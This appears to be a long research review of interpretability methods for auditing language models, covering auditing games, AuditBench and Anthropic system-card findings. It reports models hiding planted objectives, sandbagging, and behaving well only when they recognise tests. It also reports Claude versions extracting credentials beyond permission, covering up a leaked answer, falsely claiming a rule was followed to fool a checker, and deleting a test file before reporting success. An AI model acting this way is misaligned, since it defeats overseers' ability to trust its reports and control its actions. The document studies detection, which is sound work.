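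Orgad and colleagues also say that a successful method should beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, work in varied settings, and leave other abilities intact. Few of the experiments with internal signals meet all three criteria.

| Experiment | Effect on behaviour | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | Unwanted traits weaker after fine-tuning | Little or no loss on MMLU |
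| Strengthening GPT-4o's assistant feature | Misalignment below 1% | Incoherent answers below 1% |
| Features as rewards, trained model alone | 10% fewer hallucinations | Ten-benchmark average unchanged, MMLU down 2 points |
| Features as rewards, with probes running | 58% fewer hallucinations | More computing for each answer |
| PROPEL | Not a safety experiment | About twice as many useful coding tasks |
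| Weight-sparse transformers | Easier to inspect | Less capable for their size |

Preventative steering and features as rewards provide the best evidence that an internal signal can improve behaviour with little loss of ability. The assistant feature may do the same, but the coherence of its answers is not enough to show that.

No experiment clearly made one model both safer and more capable in general. Features as rewards came closest, because a model that invents fewer facts is more useful and less likely to mislead people, but the model's scores on other tasks did not rise. PROPEL might lead to more capable models without making them safer. It is also the clearest sign that developers can use the same probing methods purely to speed up training.

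Only the weight-sparse transformers clearly gave up ability for readable circuits. Those circuits make a model safer only if somebody uses them to find or fix a fault, and a developer is unlikely to accept a much weaker model for the chance to do so. This tradeoff may make more sense for a small model that researchers build to study how networks work than for one the public uses.

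## Controlled tests against random networks, simpler methods and planted flaws

When Goodfire trained a model on a probe's outputs, a second model could check those outputs using web search. Most claims about a network's internals can't be checked this way, and a method can produce convincing explanations even when it has found nothing. Researchers therefore use tests that a bad method should fail. They run the method on an untrained network, compare it with a simpler method, or check whether it can find a flaw that someone else has planted.

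### Networks that have learned nothing

Suppose a method appears to explain how an image network recognises birds. If researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, it can no longer recognise anything, so the explanation should change completely. If the explanation stays much the same, it must come from the picture, the network's architecture or the method itself.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the network's weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the result as evidence that saliency maps do not capture what a network has learned. A method that picks out strong edges will trace the outline of a bird whatever the network does, so its map can look right even when the network has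 learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of test on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the ordinary trained models with three alternatives:

- untrained models, with their weights as they stood before the first step of training
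- randomised models, whose weights the researchers had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread
- a noise control, in which a trained model received random numbers in place of each token's code, so that the same word never looked the same twice

A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature. A judge then used the description to decide whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

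In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that such scores distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The likely reason is that text itself is sparse. The word "violin", for example, is rare, and even a random network gives it a consistent pattern of activations. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that pattern, and "the word violin" will describe the feature accurately. The score measures how well the description fits the feature, not whether the feature came from training.

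Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If pᵢ is the share that falls on token i, the spread is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A feature that responds only to "violin" has H = 0. One that responds equally to "violin", "cello", "flute" and "trumpet" has H = 2, and is more likely to represent something like musical instruments. H rose from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in randomised ones. Heap and colleagues also cite work on models trained to play chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. So autoencoders do find some structure produced by training, but the usual scores don't measure this. Researchers who report a high score for a large model's features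 should also report the score for a random copy.

### A statistical remedy

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a test on pure noise gives a false positive one time in twenty, so 1,000 tests will produce about 50. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for 1,000 tests gives 0.00005.

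The paper repeats the mistake on purpose with BERT, an older language model, after giving it random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for internal measurements that correlated with whether a review was favourable. Several did, but the correlations were too weak to remain significant after the correction. A probe also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. This is possible because a random network still turns "awful" and "wonderful" into different activations, and a probe trained on labelled examples can learn which activations go with which sentiment.

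The remedy is to compare a trained network with random copies of itself as well as with chance. Suppose a probe for sentiment is right 85% of the time on a trained model, and between 65% and 72% of the time on 20 randomised copies. Against guessing, the probe appears to have found 35 points' worth of information. Against the best of the random copies, training explains only 13. The copies also give a measure of how easily the result could be an accident:

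p = (1 + r)/(B + 1)

Here B is the number of randomised copies and r is the number that score at least as well as the trained model. If none of the 20 copies does, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. When the researchers applied this kind of test to probes, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially.

Besides randomising the whole network, researchers can randomise a single block of layers to see whether a finding depends on it, or use a partly trained copy to see when a mechanism appears. They can also shuffle the labels to check that a probe isn't so flexible that it can fit any labels. Several of these checks need at most one pass through the network, so they are practical even for large models.

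None of these tests helps much when several incompatible explanations fit the same trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network, using it to answer a set of questions about the network, and measuring its average error. The choice of questions matters because the rival explanations of the six-component network from Hadad and colleagues predict its outputs equally well, and only questions about removing components reveal their errors. When several explanations still fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and studies of what people find understandable.

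### Random directions and unfamiliar text

Steering needs a random control too, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Anthropic had earlier built a direction from six questions and used it as a probe to catch such models. Steering with it worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor would not normally know the trigger.

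This does not contradict Anthropic's result, since a probe can detect a signal that does not help cause the behaviour. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. That is a reason for some caution about preventative steering, because the evidence that it preserved the model's abilities came largely from MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

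Testing an explanation on different text can also expose it as false. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study in which researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT. On another dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to quite different sentences. They also describe a 2023 attempt by DeepMind to find the parts of Chinchilla that handled one task. The work took months, and the parts did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. An explanation that holds for only one format may still be correct for that format, but a safety team could not rely on it for new inputs.

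### Simpler methods on the same task

An interpretability method can find something real and still be useless if another method gives the same result or a better one with less work. In March 2025 Google DeepMind reported a comparison of two ways to detect harmful intent in users' messages. One was a linear probe trained on the model's raw activations, and the other was a classifier that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder.

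The Google DeepMind team expected the features to do better on unfamiliar kinds of message, because a classifier built from recognisable features should depend less on accidents in its training data, such as a phrase that happened to be common in the harmful examples. The team concluded that this prediction was largely false. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the autoencoders did worse than the simple baseline. The team had similarly poor results when it used autoencoders for unlearning, or making a model forget something.

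One plausible reason is that a probe uses all of the activations, including whatever the autoencoder leaves out. The probe is also trained on labelled examples of the exact property it needs to detect, while the autoencoder learned its features beforehand, without labels for harmful intent.

AxBench, another benchmark from 2025, compared ways of steering two of Google's Gemma models towards a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning came next. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. This weakens the case for feature steering as a way of controlling a chatbot, since every user can already write a prompt. The result matters less for uses that a prompt cannot serve, such as suppressing a tendency that the model does not report when asked.

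In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap ran comparisons for single neurons. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using automated descriptions of each neuron, the passages that activated it most and what it added to the model's output. The method doesn't need labelled examples or a second network.

| Task | Neurons compared with | Result for neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Keyword search and similarity search | Generally better |
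| Detecting harmful text | Classifiers trained on labelled examples | Usually worse |
| Steering behaviour | Trained steering methods | About as good |

A developer who has good labelled examples of some misuse should therefore train a classifier. A developer who has just learned of the misuse may have no examples, so the fair comparison is with keyword search, and neurons generally work better than that. Because labels take time to collect, a method that does nearly as well without them can be useful. How much worse it can acceptably be depends on how much harm a missed case would do.

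### The pragmatic approach and its critics

Disappointments with autoencoders helped turn Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind away from complete reverse-engineering. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. It now considers this a tactical mistake, because nobody knew how small the errors had to be or what reducing them would make possible. The team learned more once it tested autoencoders on tasks they could fail.

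It recommends starting with a goal for making advanced AI safe, then finding a task on today's models that would show progress towards it. If the goal is to discover a model's hidden goals, the task might be to uncover one that colleagues have planted. It advises trying prompting, probes and other simple methods first, and inventing something more complicated only when these fail. Curiosity-driven work still has a place, but with a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and a test of the result at the end. The test can be a prediction, for example that removing a single direction thought to control refusal will make a model comply with requests it would have refused.

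The team still thinks autoencoders are good at finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows any facts about a person or place. Once researchers know what they are looking for, the team thinks they do better to collect examples of it. It also accepts that results on a task can be misleading. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model thinking "I should lie now", would score well on a benchmark full of them but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

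The team sees full reverse-engineering as one bet among several. It cannot rule out that the bet would succeed with more time and money, but it wants to judge it by results on tasks, and admits that this is probably the more controversial part of its position.

Cammarata's essay on neurons contains the best answer to DeepMind's poor results available to defenders of the older programme, though it is not a direct reply to them. The results came from autoencoders, which Cammarata thinks researchers can do without. If Cammarata is right about how readable neurons are, the results show that the field chose the wrong method, and they don't count against the original project. That project might even be more promising than before, because AI agents can now run many experiments on neurons.

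That answer explains away a failure without showing a success. Shone and Dunlap's comparisons come closest to the test DeepMind asked for, and in them neurons were useful but performed somewhat worse than trained classifiers. A commenter on Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay offers another version of the defence. In a small language model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, 13 of 15 features had almost no effect when removed one at a time. Groups of features that tended to be active together had larger effects, and three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is weak evidence because it is one experiment described in a comment, but it shows how a result can depend on the unit researchers choose to test.

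The two sides also differ in their time horizons. DeepMind's team wants its work to produce benefits within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives much sooner. Someone who expects to have several decades can pursue basic science with no early results. The team replies that even then, research with regular feedback tends to make more progress for the same effort.

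Today's comparisons might also undervalue work on internals, because prompting a model or reading its written reasoning is a strong baseline only while the model puts its thinking into words. Lindsey reports growing concern at Anthropic that these methods will get worse as models do more of their thinking internally. A probe that only matches reading the written reasoning today could still work in a few years, when reading the reasoning no longer does. This supports tools that read activations, including simple ones, more than a complete account of the network.

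### An auditing game with human teams

Planting a flaw in a model lets researchers test a tool against a known answer. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic graders used in training, by exploiting their supposed biases. One such bias favored chocolate in recipes, whether or not it belonged. The first team also trained the model to conceal what it was doing.

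*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing its objective.

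The game therefore shows that investigators with full access can uncover a hidden objective. It doesn't show how much the autoencoders helped, because the team without them also lacked the training data. A fairer test would have given two teams the data and only one of them the autoencoders, but even that would have proved little with only four teams. The same people also can't replay the game once they know the answer.

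A later game, in December 2025, had less encouraging results. It included models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Neither conversation nor simple tools for reading the models' internals could reliably distinguish a sandbagging model from a weak one. Further training did expose sandbagging by restoring the hidden abilities, but it also improved some honest models and so risked false accusations.

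### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which they could run repeatedly with its memory wiped each time. They trained 14 behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some behaviours were obvious, such as flattering every user, while others appeared only in certain situations. One model favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave nothing but praise to people who worked at Anthropic.

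The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method trained the model to imitate answers that did not reveal it, and a harsher one also penalised answers that did. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them made 56 models.

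The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with its target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model with each set of tools. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
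|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They did well because a helper model wrote and ran a varied set of prompts for each one. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the three tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat.

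Tools that read or changed activations gave mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues averaged five of them, including sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering, and compared the average with chat alone:

| How the model learned its behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Success up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | Change of less than 1 point |
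| Documents | Penalties for confessing | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Penalties for confessing | 3.8 points worse |

The chat-only figure for each row comes from 224 runs. If the runs were independent, chance would typically move it by about 3 points, so the two losses may be due to chance. The gain in the first row is less likely to be chance, but those models were the easiest to audit, and the prompting tools did far better on them. One of these tools, which has the model continue raw text, succeeded 86.6% of the time. On the hardest models, in the last row, nothing worked well, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

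Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit on any of the four types of model, but they helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in one run out of 16. With an autoencoder, it noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. With either of two prompting tools, it succeeded in 15. The model was among the twelve that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so all of these scores may be somewhat too high.

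### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

Some tools found the right evidence but did not improve the result. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating.

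Other tools hurt the investigation by producing false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent time pursuing them. In runs where the investigator read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as in runs with chat alone. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its questions to test ideas from them, such as a wish for self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted behaviours. The investigator also left some tools unused, never trying plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

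AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with a particular investigator, and a better investigator might get more out of the same tool. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) trained Haiku 4.5 as an investigator. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, and the improvement carried over to AuditBench's models. The training rewarded better investigation, not better access to internals, so it also raises the baseline that an interpretability tool has to beat.

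A tool that describes activations in plain English may be easier for an agent to use than one that lists features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model, one to turn a set of activations into a description and the other to rebuild the activations from that description alone. If the activations encode that the user is a nurse, a description that mentions this should make the reconstruction more accurate, so training favours informative descriptions.

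Agents with these descriptions did better than the baselines on an automated auditing test. They could succeed even without the flawed model's training data, which the losing team in the 2025 game also lacked. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward truth or clarity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods, and an auditor would have to do the same.

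Auditors can use neurons more directly, by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Shone and Dunlap did this for models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a trait from another model through seemingly unrelated data. They found neurons behind the trained behaviour and used the comparison to build auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They also found that fine-tuning tends to reuse functions that neurons already had, so a neuron's old description still helps an auditor understand what it does after fine-tuning.

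### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because designers add them on purpose, usually in one short burst of training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training alters only a small and readable part of a model's representations. A flaw that developed gradually during pretraining would be mixed up with everything else the model learned, so an auditor who compares neurons before and after fine-tuning would have no similar model without the flaw to use as a baseline. The large differences between AuditBench's four types of model also suggest that detection depends on how a flaw was introduced. Changing the training method alone lowered the average success rate across tools from 51.3% to 22.2%, and nobody knows which type, if any, a naturally flawed model would resemble.

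Tests on known flaws also favour tools that find the kinds of behaviour the test designers had in mind. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. With Petri's summaries, the investigator identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. A developer who had tested Petri only on the first behaviour would have thought it a clear improvement over chat.

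The benchmark also can't measure how often an investigator would flag a sound model, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 models have a flaw and an audit detects it 80% of the time. If the audit also flags 10% of the sound models, it will flag 80 flawed models and 90 sound ones, so more than half of the models it flags will be sound. Ten guesses per run make this worse in practice, because even when one guess is right, someone has to check the other nine.

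Rosu and Wang ran into the same problem during training. Under their first reward schemes, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They had to add targets with nothing planted and switch to a reward that compared two investigations of the same target. With these changes, the auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. But Rosu and Wang planted the flaws in their training targets with hidden instructions, which are cruder than the flaws a model learns on its own.

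A few tests concern faults that nobody planted. Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had tried to make them unlearn dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models did badly on an exam in the subject, so by that measure the unlearning had worked. But when Shone and Dunlap looked at the neurons, they found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods that worked on more than the original exam seem to rely on something like a backdoor, in which certain inputs switch the model into a state where it answers badly. Someone who bypassed the switch might recover the knowledge. The exam could not have revealed this, because a model gets the same mark whether the knowledge is hidden or removed.

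## What interpretability has contributed to released models

Anthropic examines the internals of new Claude models before releasing them, and publishes some of the results in its system cards, the reports that cover a model's abilities, tests and risks. These cards are the most detailed public evidence on whether interpretability helps with models that people use. Most of the faults they describe arose by accident during training, so the researchers didn't know in advance what was wrong, unlike the designers of auditing games, who plant the faults themselves. A finding is the strongest evidence that interpretability helped if ordinary testing had missed it and the developer changed something as a result.

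### Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test

Safety testers often put a model in a made-up scenario that tempts it to misbehave, for example by giving it a chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, resisted the temptation in all 100 scenarios in one set, but more than 80% of the time it also remarked that the scenario looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it recognised tests, it might behave worse with real users, and testers could not tell this from its scores.

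In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one. Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those that had strengthened most on tests of misbehaviour. The researchers then reran the tests while subtracting directions connected with being tested, one at a time. Ten of the 14 directions were features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real.

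| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 with one direction subtracted | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 temptations | 0% harmful | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 0% | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The most effective direction erased most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over its predecessor on the temptations, but very little of it on research sabotage. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain part of the improvement, and how much it explains depends heavily on the scenario.

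Ten random features of the same strength produced no harmful actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase. That control is weaker for the directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not match the strength of those directions to that of the random features. A direction might also combine recognising a test with behaving ethically, in which case subtracting it would remove both. In one run, the altered model deleted incriminating files without any of its usual deliberation, which could mean steering had damaged its reasoning.

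In the experiment, the altered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests, and recommended examining a model's internals as a standard part of safety testing before release.

### Describing activations in words

Subtracting a direction works only if researchers already know what to look for. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in plain English, need no such guess. Anthropic used their describing half, the activation verbalizer, on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Like the Jacobian lens, it reads the activations at a single token, but it can express a whole thought instead of a list of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it together with the half that rebuilds the activations, the reconstructor, in three steps:

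1. Cut passages of text off at random points, record the target model's activations at the last token, and have another model summarise each passage up to that point.
2. Train the verbalizer, a copy of the target model, to write the summary from the activations, and the reconstructor, a shortened copy, to produce the activations from the summary.
3. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of new activations. Reward those from which the reconstructor rebuilds the activations most accurately, and keep training the reconstructor to do this better.

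Without the first two steps, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received activations in place of a word. The researchers measure progress by the share of the variation in the activations that the descriptions preserve:

share preserved = 1 − (average squared error)/(average squared error from always guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the descriptions reduce it to 0.15, the share is 0.7. The share was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers, adds that the descriptions become more informative as the reconstruction improves.

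The descriptions can still be false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such an error may do little harm, since a passage that did name the chronicle would probably produce similar activations. Verbalizers made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which more training did not reduce.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's general theme are more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur at several neighbouring tokens. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

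These checks only work for facts that can be looked up, such as whether a passage mentions a chronicle, so they can't establish whether a model suspects that it is being tested.

Researchers found independent evidence when they investigated why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly referred to a user whose first language was really Russian, even before the message mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is one of the clearest published cases in which reading a model's activations led developers to the source of a fault. Searching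 the training data for mismatched languages would also have revealed the problem, but developers would first have had to think of looking there.

Interpretability also changed how the researchers understood a false report. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, together with a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the calculator's different result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. A plan to deceive the user, which the output alone might suggest, would have required earlier references. A circuit analysis confirmed that the model's own answer had more influence than the calculator's.

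### Unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made much more use of these tools in April 2026, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. It ran a verbalizer at the start of each of the model's replies in automated safety tests, after removing conversations that openly mentioned testing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), 83.0% of the replies showed no sign that the model recognised a test, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed some sign. In most of that last group, the model did not state its suspicion.

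For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 replies from real programming sessions at Anthropic, and seven (0.3%) showed unspoken awareness. The difference suggests that the verbalizer detects something real, but programming sessions are also calmer than the tests, which involve threats of shutdown and evidence of crimes. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms might be more common in real conversations with similarly high stakes.

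Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a better comparison with Opus 4.6 by rewriting test scenarios to be more realistic. Signs of test awareness became rarer, as expected if the descriptions track that awareness. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each conversation and counted the model as aware if any of them referred to a test. Under this rule, even an independent 1% chance of a false alarm per description would flag 39% of ordinary conversations. The rule flagged only two of 50 programming sessions, both about designing tests, so the false alarm rate per description in ordinary programming must have been much lower than 1%.

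Anthropic also built a probe for Mythos Preview from prompts that did and did not describe a situation as a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so at least one of the two tools must often be wrong. The researchers had more confidence in cases that both flagged. In one, a simulated user of an invented online black market tried to buy enriched uranium. The model refused, citing nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's output described the conversation as a safety test.

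To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers subtracted three directions from an early version of the model. The directions represented being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Harmful behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with a direction subtracted, the model behaved better overall than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without steering.

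Later cards show the same pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Testers now know to treat a good score on an artificial scenario with some caution. They would have underestimated the problem if they had read only what models write.

### Features that were active during reckless actions

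Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes pursued a user's goal in ways the user would not have wanted. One version was asked to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it lacked the credentials to sign. After the user insisted that it had done so before, it searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active while it did this. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model represented the actions as risky, but not as clear evidence that it represented them as wrong.

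The researchers then tested which internal states make such actions more likely. They took records of real sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and cut each one off just before the action. They had the model continue each record many times while they added different directions to its activations.

| Direction added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
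|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as peaceful or relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration or paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful traits, such as cautious or analytical | More | Fewer |

Steering the model toward positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, although a developer might have expected a calmer model to be safer. This is probably because positive emotions led the model to act at once, while negative ones led it to stop and think, which made the risks more prominent. Without any steering, positive emotion directions also tended to be stronger just before destructive actions than before harmless ones in similar sessions. The two results support each other, but both come from an early version of the model in which destructive actions were more common.

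Subtracting the feature for unsafe and risky code made the model look for credentials less often, because the model then did the task by ordinary means. Adding the feature had the same effect, because the model recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other situations, adding a moderate amount of such a feature made the bad action more likely, but adding more stopped it.

Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden action and disapproval of it. A simple formula shows how that could produce a rise followed by a fall. Suppose that adding a feature at strength s increases the tendency to act by s and the tendency to refuse by s². The net effect is

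s − s²

which rises to 0.25 when s is 0.5, returns to zero when s is 1, and is negative beyond that. A developer who wanted a more cautious model and amplified its risk feature slightly could therefore make it more reckless. The label "unsafe and risky code" was accurate, but only experiments could reveal what changing the feature would do.

Interpretability was less successful at explaining how the behaviour arose. When the researchers compared the model before and after the later stages of training, they found that cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased most, while deception and destructive actions had declined modestly. They could not trace these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. A simple text search was more successful, finding training examples that directly rewarded closely related behaviour.

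Anthropic believes that reckless actions were much rarer and less severe in the final version of Mythos Preview, but the analysis of the model's internals does not establish why. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for users, and that its internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive.

### The leaked answer

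In another session, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number without reporting the leak, and widened the margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

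No worrying features were active while the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features related to cheating and privileged information became strongly active. Features related to avoiding suspicion then became active as the model chose the margin of error, and the verbalizer's output described an attempt to cheat while keeping plausible deniability.

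The internal evidence helped distinguish an innocent mistake from the cover-up that followed. But anyone who read the model's written reasoning could have discovered the cover-up, because the model explained there why it had widened the range. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to models' behaviour, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

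A second case shows what a verbalizer might add when a model's written reasoning reveals less. Mythos Preview had instructions to complete a task without macros, small programs inside a document. It used them anyway and added a line at the top of its code saying it had not. Nothing it wrote mentioned being graded, but the verbalizer described the line as a trick to mislead an automatic checker. The false line was visible in the code, so the verbalizer added only a likely motive. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning about a grader caused the model to write the line.

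The tools sometimes gave different results. In a third session, the model deleted a test file it was not supposed to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's output referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, while the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for a grader. The researchers trusted the verbalizer because its references were so persistent, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned a grader feature. However, the model's instructions had mentioned rewards for passing tests, so the verbalizer may partly have been describing the instructions.

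### Monitoring during training and in use

These cases came from close study of single conversations. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also monitored features across large numbers of training sessions. The researchers chose features for deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and similar concepts, and flagged a session if any of these features was more active than in 99% of a reference set. For each feature, this threshold would flag about 10,000 of a million ordinary sessions. A Claude model therefore grouped the flagged sessions and removed those with an innocent explanation, such as a story in which a character lies. People then read the most worrying groups.

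One session flagged this way revealed a bug in the training setup. The model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt became active. The result was a valid solution, so a check of the outcome alone might have passed it. The researchers worried that rewarding such workarounds could teach the model to ignore restrictions in general.

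Anthropic reports that it sometimes fixed training problems this monitoring revealed. This is the card's most direct evidence that looking at a model's internals changed what the developer did. But the card includes only a few examples and no figures for how many flags were real problems or how many problems the monitoring missed. Anthropic did not use the features as a reward, so the model had no direct incentive to hide the signals.

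Developers can also run probes while people use a model. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little work. For each token, a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations, while a linear probe that reads 8,000 activations needs about 16,000. Running a second large model on every conversation could take as much computation as running the first.

Serious misuse is rare, so most of the conversations a probe flags are likely to be harmless. A probe is therefore more useful for choosing which conversations a slower, more accurate system should check than for blocking users on its own. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the slower system has to check only about 1% of all conversations.

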